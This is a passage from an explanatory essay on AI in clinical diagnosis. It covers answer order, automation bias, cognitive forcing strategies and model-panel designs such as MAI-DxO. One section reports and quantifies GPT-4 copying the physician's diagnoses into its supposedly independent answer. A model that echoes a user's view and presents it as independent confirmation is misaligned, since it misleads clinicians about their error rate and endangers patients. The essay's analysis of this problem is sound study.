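Chance is unlikely to explain why either group scored above 75%. But chance could easily explain the three-point difference between the two orders, because the confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of model-second to 7.6 points in favour of model-first. The team planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that is harder to explain by chance.

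A physician who adopted all the model's answers would have scored about 87%, above the average for either group, so the model-first physicians' advantage doesn't show that they reasoned better.

The 75% is also an imperfect baseline, because it comes from the model-second group's own first answers and not from a separate control group. The rise to 82% therefore compares physicians' second attempts at a case with their first, and a second look might have helped a little without any AI. In an earlier trial with the same vignettes, access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their customised version of GPT-4. They may be right, but experience with AI could also have contributed, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs.

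Some of the model-second physicians' answers got worse after they saw the model's response, but far more improved. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth four points, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. Eleven of the 12 lost a single point, which could mean that a physician replaced the best diagnosis with a merely plausible one or chose a less useful test. Perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

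Almost all the physicians (96% to 97%) agreed that seeing the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. In the model-second group, some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

### How much of the agreement was copying

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the model's "independent" analysis often resembled what the physician had just pasted in. The team then took 29 model-second and 29 model-first cases from two of the six vignettes and compared the model's five diagnoses with the three that a model-second physician had given before using AI.

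The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model answered after seeing the physician's list, and in 3% when it answered first. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases when the model answered second and 24% when it answered first. Both comparisons used the answers of the physicians who answered before the model, so a difference between the two groups of physicians cannot explain the gap.

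The 3% shows how often the lists would match completely without any influence. Suppose the model takes over the physician's whole list in a share c of cases and otherwise matches it 3% of the time. Then:

0.48 = c + (1 − c) × 0.03, so c ≈ 0.46

The same calculation for next steps gives about 0.37. Under this simple model, GPT-4 copied the full list in a little under half of cases.

The 48% estimate is rough because it rests on 29 cases and only two vignettes. With 29 cases, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 66%. The model could also include the physician's diagnoses without giving up others, since it had five places to fill and could list all three of hers, add two of its own and still rank one of its own first. GPT-4o judged whether two diagnoses matched, and it may have been more likely to find a match when the model repeated the physician's wording, which would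 exaggerate the gap.

The analysis could also understate how much the model copies. It counts only complete overlap, so it misses cases in which the model copied two of the three diagnoses. Some physicians in the model-second group also mistakenly pasted in the case without their own diagnoses, so the model had nothing to copy. The Stanford and Microsoft simulations, which reused some of these physicians' lists, also suggest that much of the gap is real.

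### What copying costs

A worked example shows why this matters even if the model's answers remain fairly accurate. Assume that a clinician is right in 70% of cases and a model in 80%, and that their errors are independent. When both are wrong, assume a one-in-three chance that they give the same wrong answer. Multiplying the rates gives the expected results for 100 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
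|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 56 | 14 |
| Clinician wrong | 24 | 6 |

The clinician and the model agree in the 56 cases where both are right and in two of the six where both are wrong, so when they agree, they are right in 56 of 58 cases (97%). The model disagrees with 28 of the clinician's 30 errors (93%), giving the right answer in 24 cases and a different wrong answer in four.

Now suppose the model copies the clinician in half of the cases, regardless of whether she is right. In those 50 cases they always agree, and she is right in 35. In the other 50, they agree in 29 and are right in 28. Altogether:

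agreement is right in (35 + 28) ÷ (50 + 29) = 63 ÷ 79 ≈ 80% of cases

the model disagrees with 14 ÷ 30 ≈ 47% of the clinician's errors

A clinician whose model sometimes copies her diagnosis will think her chance of error is 3% when it is 20% if she takes its agreement as independent confirmation. An independent model would agree with 80% of her correct diagnoses and 6.7% of her wrong ones, so its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 12. Copying raises those rates to 90% and 53%, which lowers the ratio to 1.7.

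Copying halves the number of disagreements, from 42 to 21 per 100 cases, but doesn't make the remaining ones more reliable. With or without copying, the model is right in 57% of disagreements, the clinician in 33% and neither in 10%. A hospital that judged software by how often doctors agreed with it would prefer the copying model, because copying raises agreement from 58% to 79%.

In practice, clinicians' and models' errors are not independent. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions before seeing a model's answer, which had been produced without theirs. The model was wrong in 44 of the 215 cases where the physician had been wrong (20%) and in 48 of the 521 where the physician had been right (9%), presumably because some questions are hard for both.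 If the model in the worked example were also 2.2 times as likely to be wrong when the clinician was wrong, the 97% would fall to 95% and the 93% to 89%.

It also matters how often the clinician and the model give the same wrong answer. For example, they may both blame heart failure when a patient known to have it has ankles swollen from another cause. If their wrong answers always matched, the answers they agreed on would be right 90% of the time, and the model would disagree with 80% of the clinician's errors.

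On a ward, the clinician's and the model's errors may be much more closely linked than in either calculation, because both depend on the same history. The trial's vignettes gave both of them the findings, but a real record could mislead both by leaving out a finding such as Mrs Hall's aching calf. The figures of 97% and 93% are best taken as what a nearly ideal second reader could offer.

### When the clinician copies the model

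Asking the model first keeps its opinion independent but makes the clinician's less so. In the worked example, the model makes 20 errors, and a clinician who has formed her own view disagrees with 18 of them. If she adopts the model's suggestion in half of the cases, she disagrees with nine, and a hospital that relies on her to catch the model's mistakes loses half of that protection.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured this risk with an older kind of predictive model. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

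The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. They told 27 radiologists that suggested ratings came from a new AI product. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

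Physicians can often decide whether to ask an LLM for advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

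In one vignette, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a different and usually fatal nerve disease. According to Bihorac, it cited as evidence an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

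*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. Participants given flawed recommendations averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. They named the right leading diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. Only half of the recommendations they received contained errors. If the accurate half helped both groups equally, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice the average, or 28 points.

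Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training helped. Because it had no group without AI, it also cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice or only failed to help them. GPT-4o would probably not make serious errors in half of such cases on its own, so the trial shows how vulnerable physicians are to errors, but not how often errors will mislead them in practice.

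### Evidence that contradicts the model

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who trust a wrong recommendation can still learn from what happens to their patients. Each of 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease that could be treated with an invented drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as hardly sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

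The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians followed the labels and so produced results that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with 48% of the others, only because fewer of the others had received the drug. A diagnosis in a chart can gain support in a similar way when doctors treat and test only for that diagnosis.

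To detect the error, a physician had to limit her comparison to the patients she had treated. She would typically have treated about 27 with one label and 17 with the other, and with so few patients, chance could produce or hide a gap of up to 28 points. A physician who began with good reason to trust the labels could therefore still reasonably believe in a modest difference at the end.

In a second experiment, 118 physicians made an error that is harder to excuse. This time 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. They had treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw few untreated recoveries for comparison.

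Vinas and colleagues always showed the label before the decision, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the opposite order would have helped. They also gave no details about the system's accuracy and chose a disease the physicians could know nothing about. Relying on the label was therefore more reasonable than relying on a model's diagnosis of Mrs Hall would be, because any physician can interpret her symptoms.

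Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which experienced primary care physicians stayed just as accurate when a model gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to the model more. The physicians' results may differ from the Lahore and mammography results because the tasks were different, since a physician can more easily reject advice about a condition she sees every week.

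A randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The result suggests that the chatbot did not cause large changes in physicians' behaviour. But if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, copying would change the notes very little, and an average could hide an occasional serious error.

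### When both commit before comparing answers

In Everett and colleagues' trial, only the first opinion in each group was independent, whether it came from the model or the physician. Both can be independent if the clinician records her answer before seeing the model's, and the software gets the model's answer in a new conversation that contains only the case.

| Order of work | Clinician answers independently | Model answers independently |
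|---|---|---|
| Model first | No | Yes |
| Clinician first, with her answer in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Both commit, then compare | Yes | Yes |

The dermatology experiment used the arrangement in the last row. The physicians answered alone, then saw the model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

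This is a clear improvement, but a much larger one was possible. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the model was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always adopted its answer would have reached that accuracy. At least one of the physician and the model was right in 94% of decisions, so a physician who always knew which to believe would have reached 94%. The two independent opinions gave physicians enough information to be more accurate than the model, but they did not use it well enough and remained less accurate.

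The citations help to explain why. The next table covers the cases in which exactly one of the two was right at first.

| Physician's judgement of the citations | Switched to the model when it was right | Kept her own answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

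Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation appeared to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, and a real but misread source could plausibly persuade a doctor more than the model's answer alone. However, the comparison isn't randomised, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

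In these disagreements, the model was right in 121 of 144 cases where its answer had apparent support and in 50 of 75 where it did not. Physicians ended with the correct answer in 70% of the supported cases and 53% of the unsupported ones. Always switching to the model's answer would have raised those figures to 84% and 67%. Physicians' caution about unsupported advice led them to reject 92% of it when it was wrong, but also two-thirds of it when it was right.

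*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers who judged first were less easily misled. According to the paper, answering first gives someone an answer to compare with the advice, which should help her notice a conflict, but she may also feel committed to that answer and resist good advice.

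Giving a diagnosis first did not reliably protect physicians from wrong AI advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 24 points and their confidence rose by 5.7.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a system described as 96% accurate. Half of the participants saw the advice first, and half gave their own answer first. The system's true accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

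Participants' accuracy with the advice fell from 81% to 58%. Those who answered first did no better overall, and in the last ten recordings they did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In those ten recordings, they had also paired each sound with a picture of a different sound, so the system's errors may not be the only reason for the result.

A participant who believed the figure of 96% had good reason to give way. Suppose she is right 75% of the time alone. With only two possible answers, one of the two must be right whenever she and the system disagree, and the odds favour the system:

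(0.25 × 0.96) : (0.75 × 0.04) = 0.24 : 0.03 = 8 : 1

But she should have been suspicious of how often the system disagreed with her. A system that was 96% accurate would disagree with her in 27% of cases (0.24 + 0.03). One that was always wrong would disagree every time she was right, or in 75% of cases. Answering first lets a participant notice this, because once she has seen the advice, she does not know what she would have said without it.

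Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, a third of those who answered first said it had, compared with 42% of the others. Those who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers over the session, although their accuracy did not fall. They seem to have concluded from the disagreements that they were making the mistakes. A clinician's independent answer is of little use as a check on the model if she assumes the model is right whenever they differ. Software that stores both answers could count the disagreements, and the hospital could investigate a sudden rise.

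### Choosing an order

The best order depends on the clinician's role. If a model is much more accurate than the doctors who use it, showing its answer first may give the best average result, because even uncritical agreement improves their answers. The three-point difference in Everett and colleagues' trial is consistent with this, though it may be due to chance. If the hospital expects doctors to catch the model's errors, they need to form their own opinion before they see its answer.

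A model meant to catch a doctor's errors should answer before it sees her diagnosis. Withholding her diagnosis from the model is much easier than keeping her judgment independent of the model's answer. In the trial, sending the case alone would have prevented the model from copying the doctor's diagnosis. The doctor can add her reasoning after the model answers, so the model can still use what she knows.

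Bihorac, who teaches AI in medicine, recommends that hospitals ask vendors to demonstrate a workflow in which the physician and the model each record an impression of the same case before either sees the other's. She also cites a review by Michael Brode that advises doctors to form an assessment before consulting AI. Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making her own assessment. That finding is not evidence that the order makes diagnosis more accurate.

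Physicians in the trial who gave their opinion before seeing the model's spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw the model's first, a difference that could be due to chance. Resolving disagreements could take much longer. In the worked example, a doctor and a model working independently would disagree in 42 of every 100 cases, and each disagreement would need another look at the patient, a further test or a colleague's opinion. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for two independent reads only when a missed diagnosis would be dangerous.

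The arrangement is also harder to apply during a conversation with a patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the software made suggestions while physicians were still taking the history and forming hypotheses. A suggestion then can prompt a question the doctor would not have asked, such as whether Mrs Hall has travelled recently. It can also steer all the doctor's remaining questions towards the first diagnosis the model suggests. Software could suggest questions during the consultation but withhold its diagnoses until the doctor has recorded hers.

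## Cognitive forcing for clinicians and for models

Even when a clinician and a model answer separately, each can settle too early on the wrong diagnosis. Cognitive forcing strategies are rules or steps that make a decision-maker stop and consider alternatives before committing. Physicians have promoted them for more than 20 years, and developers now build similar steps into AI systems. Most trials in people have found a small benefit or none. Some AI systems with such steps score well, but their developers have seldom checked whether the steps are the reason.

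### Croskerry's proposal

In safety work, a forcing function is a constraint that prevents a mistake or makes it harder to make. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) gives the example of removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody can inject them by accident. Physical barriers can't prevent a wrong diagnosis, so *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (Croskerry, 2003) proposed that clinicians learn to constrain themselves by monitoring their own thinking, recognising when a bias is likely and applying a rule to counter it. Some of Croskerry's rules are universal, while others address a specific pitfall. He expected the training to "inoculate" clinicians against diagnostic errors.

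The table shows what the main strategies would have required of Mrs Hall's emergency physician.

| Strategy | What the physician would do |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic time-out | Pause before admitting her and review the diagnosis from the beginning |
| "What else could this be?" | Name other causes of breathlessness before starting treatment |
| Ruling out the worst case | Exclude a clot before accepting heart failure |
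| Checklist | Go through a fixed list of possible causes, or of common biases |
| Structured reflection | List the findings that fit heart failure, those that don't and those that are missing |

Ten years later, there was still little evidence for most of these. Croskerry and colleagues list nine kinds of forcing function and mark four of them "no published examples", including ruling out the worst case. The evidence they cite for considering the opposite of one's first impression comes from psychology experiments, such as one on judgements of personality. Their evidence for checklists comes from trials in which checklists reduced catheter infections and surgical complications. Staff in those trials knew in advance which steps were correct and only had to remember them, whereas a doctor with a breathless patient doesn't know which item on the list matters.

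They also mention emergency physicians who assess the patient before reading the nurse's notes. This practice would have kept "query flare-up" from Mrs Hall's physician while she formed her first impression. It might also have delayed her learning something useful from the nurse, and nobody had published a test of the practice.

### Teaching people about bias

The best-known trial of Croskerry's approach found no benefit. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught 145 final-year medical students in a 90-minute seminar, while 46 others had the time for private study. The seminar covered two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and choosing a common diagnosis because similar cases come easily to mind. Students practised on cases and learned that both biases could occur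 in other settings.

More than three weeks later, all the students took a computer-based examination. Two of its cases had a second diagnosis, such as a dislocated fingertip on an X-ray that also showed a broken hand bone. Of the trained students, 52% looked for a second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the others. About half of those who looked found the right one. In two cases with an uncommon diagnosis, 45% of each group identified it.

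The study also included two cases with no second diagnosis, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported one. Students were therefore at least as likely to report a second diagnosis when there was none as when there was one. Students who follow a rule to keep looking still have to judge where to look and when to stop.

The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, so it does not exclude a modest benefit. Sherbino and colleagues trained the first eight groups of students to come through the emergency department and not the next three, rather than randomising students individually. The effect of a single seminar may also fade within three weeks. But in an earlier pilot by Sherbino, Yip and colleagues, 47 of 56 students took the test immediately after training, and the results were also poor.

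Beginners may be the wrong people to test. If they already work through a case slowly, a reminder to slow down adds little and may overload their working memory. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experts might benefit more, because they rely more on quick recognition and may be more prone to some biases.

A later randomised trial, O'Sullivan and Schofield's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), had 76 participants, ranging from students to senior physicians. Some received a checklist called SLOW, with questions about how sure they were, what information was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Participants with the checklist solved a mean of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. In separate interviews, doctors who tried the tool said that it made them more thoughtful and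 more accurate. A hospital relying on such feedback would probably have kept the tool despite the trial result.

Warnings do little partly because a biased judgement feels the same as a sound one. Croskerry and colleagues acknowledge this and add that physicians who know about biases may still not believe they are prone to them. Mrs Hall's physician could have identified anchoring in an exam question and still had no reason to suspect it in herself that afternoon, because heart failure explained most of what she saw. Even if she had suspected it, a warning would not have shown her whether to revise her diagnosis or in which direction.

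### Returning to the findings

Structured reflection requires the doctor to do more. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed a version called deliberate reflection, which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes step by step. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis. She lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but does not see. She then names alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

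For Mrs Hall, the crackles, swollen ankles and missed tablets would be listed as evidence for heart failure. The greater swelling in her left ankle would count against it, as would her need for oxygen on the second morning, after she had lost two litres of fluid. If the doctor then listed pulmonary embolism as an alternative, she would have to write down the findings she would expect. A painful calf is high on that list, so she would have a reason to ask Mrs Hall about it. The procedure only prompts the doctor to recall what she already knows, so it would not help here if she didn't know the signs of an embolism.

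Mamede and colleagues tested reflection against an induced bias in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (2010). They showed 36 Dutch residents cases with a diagnosis attached, then gave them new cases to diagnose quickly. Some of the new cases resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause. Second-year residents averaged 1.55 on these cases, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 2.19 on the others. Accuracy improved when the residents returned to the cases and reflected. No group reviewed the cases again without the reflection procedure, so extra time may explain some of the gain.

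*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises the same doubt about another of Mamede's experiments, in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but medical students less accurate. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) asked 186 students to diagnose cases either from first impressions or with a short or long form of guided reflection. Neither form made them more accurate. But *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions. It had very little effect on their confidence, so they were no better at knowing when they were wrong.

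*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared two checklists for reading heart tracings. One prompted readers to look for biases in their thinking, and the other prompted them to recall relevant facts. Neither produced significantly better diagnoses than no checklist, even for tracings that the researchers had paired with misleading information.

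The best summary of these mixed results is a meta-analysis by Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. It pooled 29 controlled studies of checklists, reflection and similar tools, with 2,732 participants and widely varying results. After the team removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand, the average benefit was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). This means the average person using a tool would score higher than about 58% of people without one. The team calls this benefit small but clinically important, and could not identify any feature that made some tools work better than others.

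The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that returning to the findings works better than general warnings. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* reports that two reviews, including the other main meta-analysis, rank deliberate reflection among the most effective methods. Teaching about bias has mostly failed in trials. Few experiments have compared the two approaches directly, and Sibbald and colleagues found that neither was clearly better.

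### When the first answer was right

A second look can also replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Suppose that a doctor's first answer is right in a proportion a of cases, that reflection corrects a proportion c of her wrong answers, and that it makes her abandon a proportion d of her right ones. Her accuracy changes by:

(1 − a) × c − a × d

Suppose, to use invented figures, that reflection corrects 20% of a clinician's wrong answers and spoils 3% of her right ones. In hard cases, where she is right half the time, her accuracy rises by 8.5 percentage points. In easy cases, where she is right 95% of the time, it falls by about 1.9 points, because her right answers outnumber her wrong ones 19 to 1. Reflection would have to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to keep her accuracy in easy cases from falling.

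This could explain why reflection has helped mainly with difficult cases, and it is a reason not to require reflection for every patient. A hospital could reserve it for diagnoses that doctors rate as uncertain, which the Swiss study of emergency diagnoses found were more often wrong. But this would miss mistakes made with confidence, and Mrs Hall's physician had no doubts. A different trigger, such as a patient not improving on treatment, would have prompted a review of her case on the second morning.

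A rule to exclude the worst case has drawbacks even if the doctor never changes her mind. About 1.1% of the breathless veterans with heart failure had a clot diagnosed within 30 days, so if doctors tested all of them for embolism, they would test about 90 patients for each clot they could find. Some of those tests would lead to unnecessary scans. The rule makes more sense for patients with a specific sign of a clot, but then it depends on the doctor looking for that sign.

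### Making people think before they accept AI advice

Designers of AI tools took up the idea because explanations had not stopped people from accepting wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrate in meals by swapping an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

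Choosing an ingredient is very different from diagnosing a patient, and in the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not protect doctors or students. Medical researchers have more recently tried to tell physicians when to be careful instead of slowing down every decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 72 physicians trained to use AI, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial follows *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points.

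Each physician assessed six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians were assigned to see the recommendations alone. The others also saw two cues, which the team calls a nudge: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's color depends on how confident three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) are in the recommendation. Each model rates its confidence, and the software takes the mean. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about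 82%, so the light would be red.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders did not know which group an answer came from. This is one of the clearer successes in the field, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The score combines the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a physician rejected a wrong diagnosis.

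The trial had no group that saw only one of the cues, so it cannot show which one helped. The statement that ChatGPT is right 90% of the time is a general warning, like those in Sherbino's seminar, but a red light is evidence about the specific case, because it means three models rated the recommendation doubtful. A physician who trusted the light without thinking harder would also have scored better. To find out whether the nudge made physicians think, the researchers would need a group that saw a light unrelated to the quality of the advice.

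The light may also work better for planted errors than for natural ones. The team altered the recommendations on purpose, and a capable model can probably spot a change that contradicts the case. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make it too. The six models in the triage experiment agreed with one another far more than with the patients' records. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, would also be judging the kind of answer it tends to produce. In Mrs Hall's case, all three raters could be confident in the diagnosis of heart failure because the chart supports it.

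The way a model presents its advice can make it easier or harder for a doctor to check. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists improved most when a model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow wrong advice. This fits the results for reflection, because a chain of reasoning gives a doctor more specific claims to compare with the scan than a list of alternatives does.

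### A challenger on the panel

Developers have tried to build the same kind of challenge into the model. In Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors who discuss a case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, calls one of them Dr. Challenger, who looks for signs of anchoring, points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The other four keep a ranked list of diagnoses, choose tests, control costs and check the panel's work for consistency.

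MAI-DxO starts with a short summary of a published case and gets further findings only by asking questions and ordering simulated tests, until it commits to a diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The system was right in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Park Jung-min of the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), general physicians were right in 22% without reference material and 36% with it. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

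The physicians were at a disadvantage because specialists would normally handle cases like those in the journal. This does not affect the more relevant comparison between the panel and the same model working alone. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 model was right in about 79% of cases on its own and 80% as a panel with a budget, but the panel's estimated testing costs were less than a third of the model's alone. Running several panels in parallel raised accuracy to 85.5%. The panel's clearest gain with o3 was therefore in cost. The budget may have hidden some gain in accuracy by discouraging useful tests, but most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) also reports that results depend heavily on the model and that the system brings only limited gains in emergency cases.

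None of these figures measures Dr. Challenger's effect on its own. The 2025 paper compares five variants of the system, which differ in whether the panel can ask questions or order tests, whether it tracks costs and whether several panels run at once, but it doesn't test the panel without Dr. Challenger. The role could account for much of the improvement in accuracy or none of it. It could even reduce accuracy on easy cases, as a second look can for a doctor.

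The benchmark also contains no clinician with a wrong working diagnosis, so the challenger can only question the panel's own early ideas. Nobody has shown that it would question a wrong diagnosis of "acute heart failure" in a referral. All five roles draw on the same knowledge, so if the model hasn't learned that heart failure and a clot can both raise natriuretic peptide, none of them will point it out. Microsoft is now testing the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The results so far come from simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they do not establish what would happen to patients.

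### Debate between models

In multi-agent debate, several models, or copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and found that it improved accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions. Debate uses many more model calls than a single answer, so a fair comparison gives one model the same number of attempts and takes its most common answer.

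Smit and colleagues made that comparison in *Should we be going MAD?* (2024), using several sets of questions, some of them medical. Debate did not reliably beat simpler methods such as voting over repeated answers. Their most useful result here comes from varying how strongly the instructions told debaters to agree or disagree. A format in which one debater has to act as a devil's advocate did much better on medical questions when the instructions asked for a high level of agreement.

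This experiment comes closer to testing the challenge than anything in the MAI-DxO paper, because the researchers varied only the amount of disagreement in the debate. It suggests that forcing models to disagree can do harm when the first answer is usually right. But the models were older and easily talked out of correct answers, and exam questions lack the misleading labels that a challenger is supposed to catch. Stronger disagreement might have helped if the prompt had included a wrong working diagnosis.

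Single instructions are much easier to test, because researchers can run the same case with and without them. The Stanford and Microsoft team tested a clinician's statement of doubt this way, and the Mount Sinai team tested its instruction to respect base rates. Both additions changed the models' answers, so a single instruction may provide at least some of the benefit of a challenge without a panel.

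### Separating the conversation from the diagnosis

Another proposal is to have one model talk to the patient and a different one make the diagnosis. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested this on 1,273 US medical licensing questions. GPT-4o mini played the patient in a three-round consultation. In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully. In the insistent version, the patient believed in a plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest without leaving anything out.

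Six models each held the consultations. After each one, either the same model or OpenAI's o1-mini, which is designed for step-by-step reasoning, read the whole record and chose an answer. The table gives accuracy, and the "loss" columns show how many points it fell when the patient was insistent.

| Model that held the consultation | Same model decides: neutral | Insistent | Loss | o1-mini decides: neutral | Insistent | Loss |
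|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 78.5% | 63.7% | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 78.3% | 65.8% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 77.8% | 67.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 78.5% | 67.3% | 11.2 |
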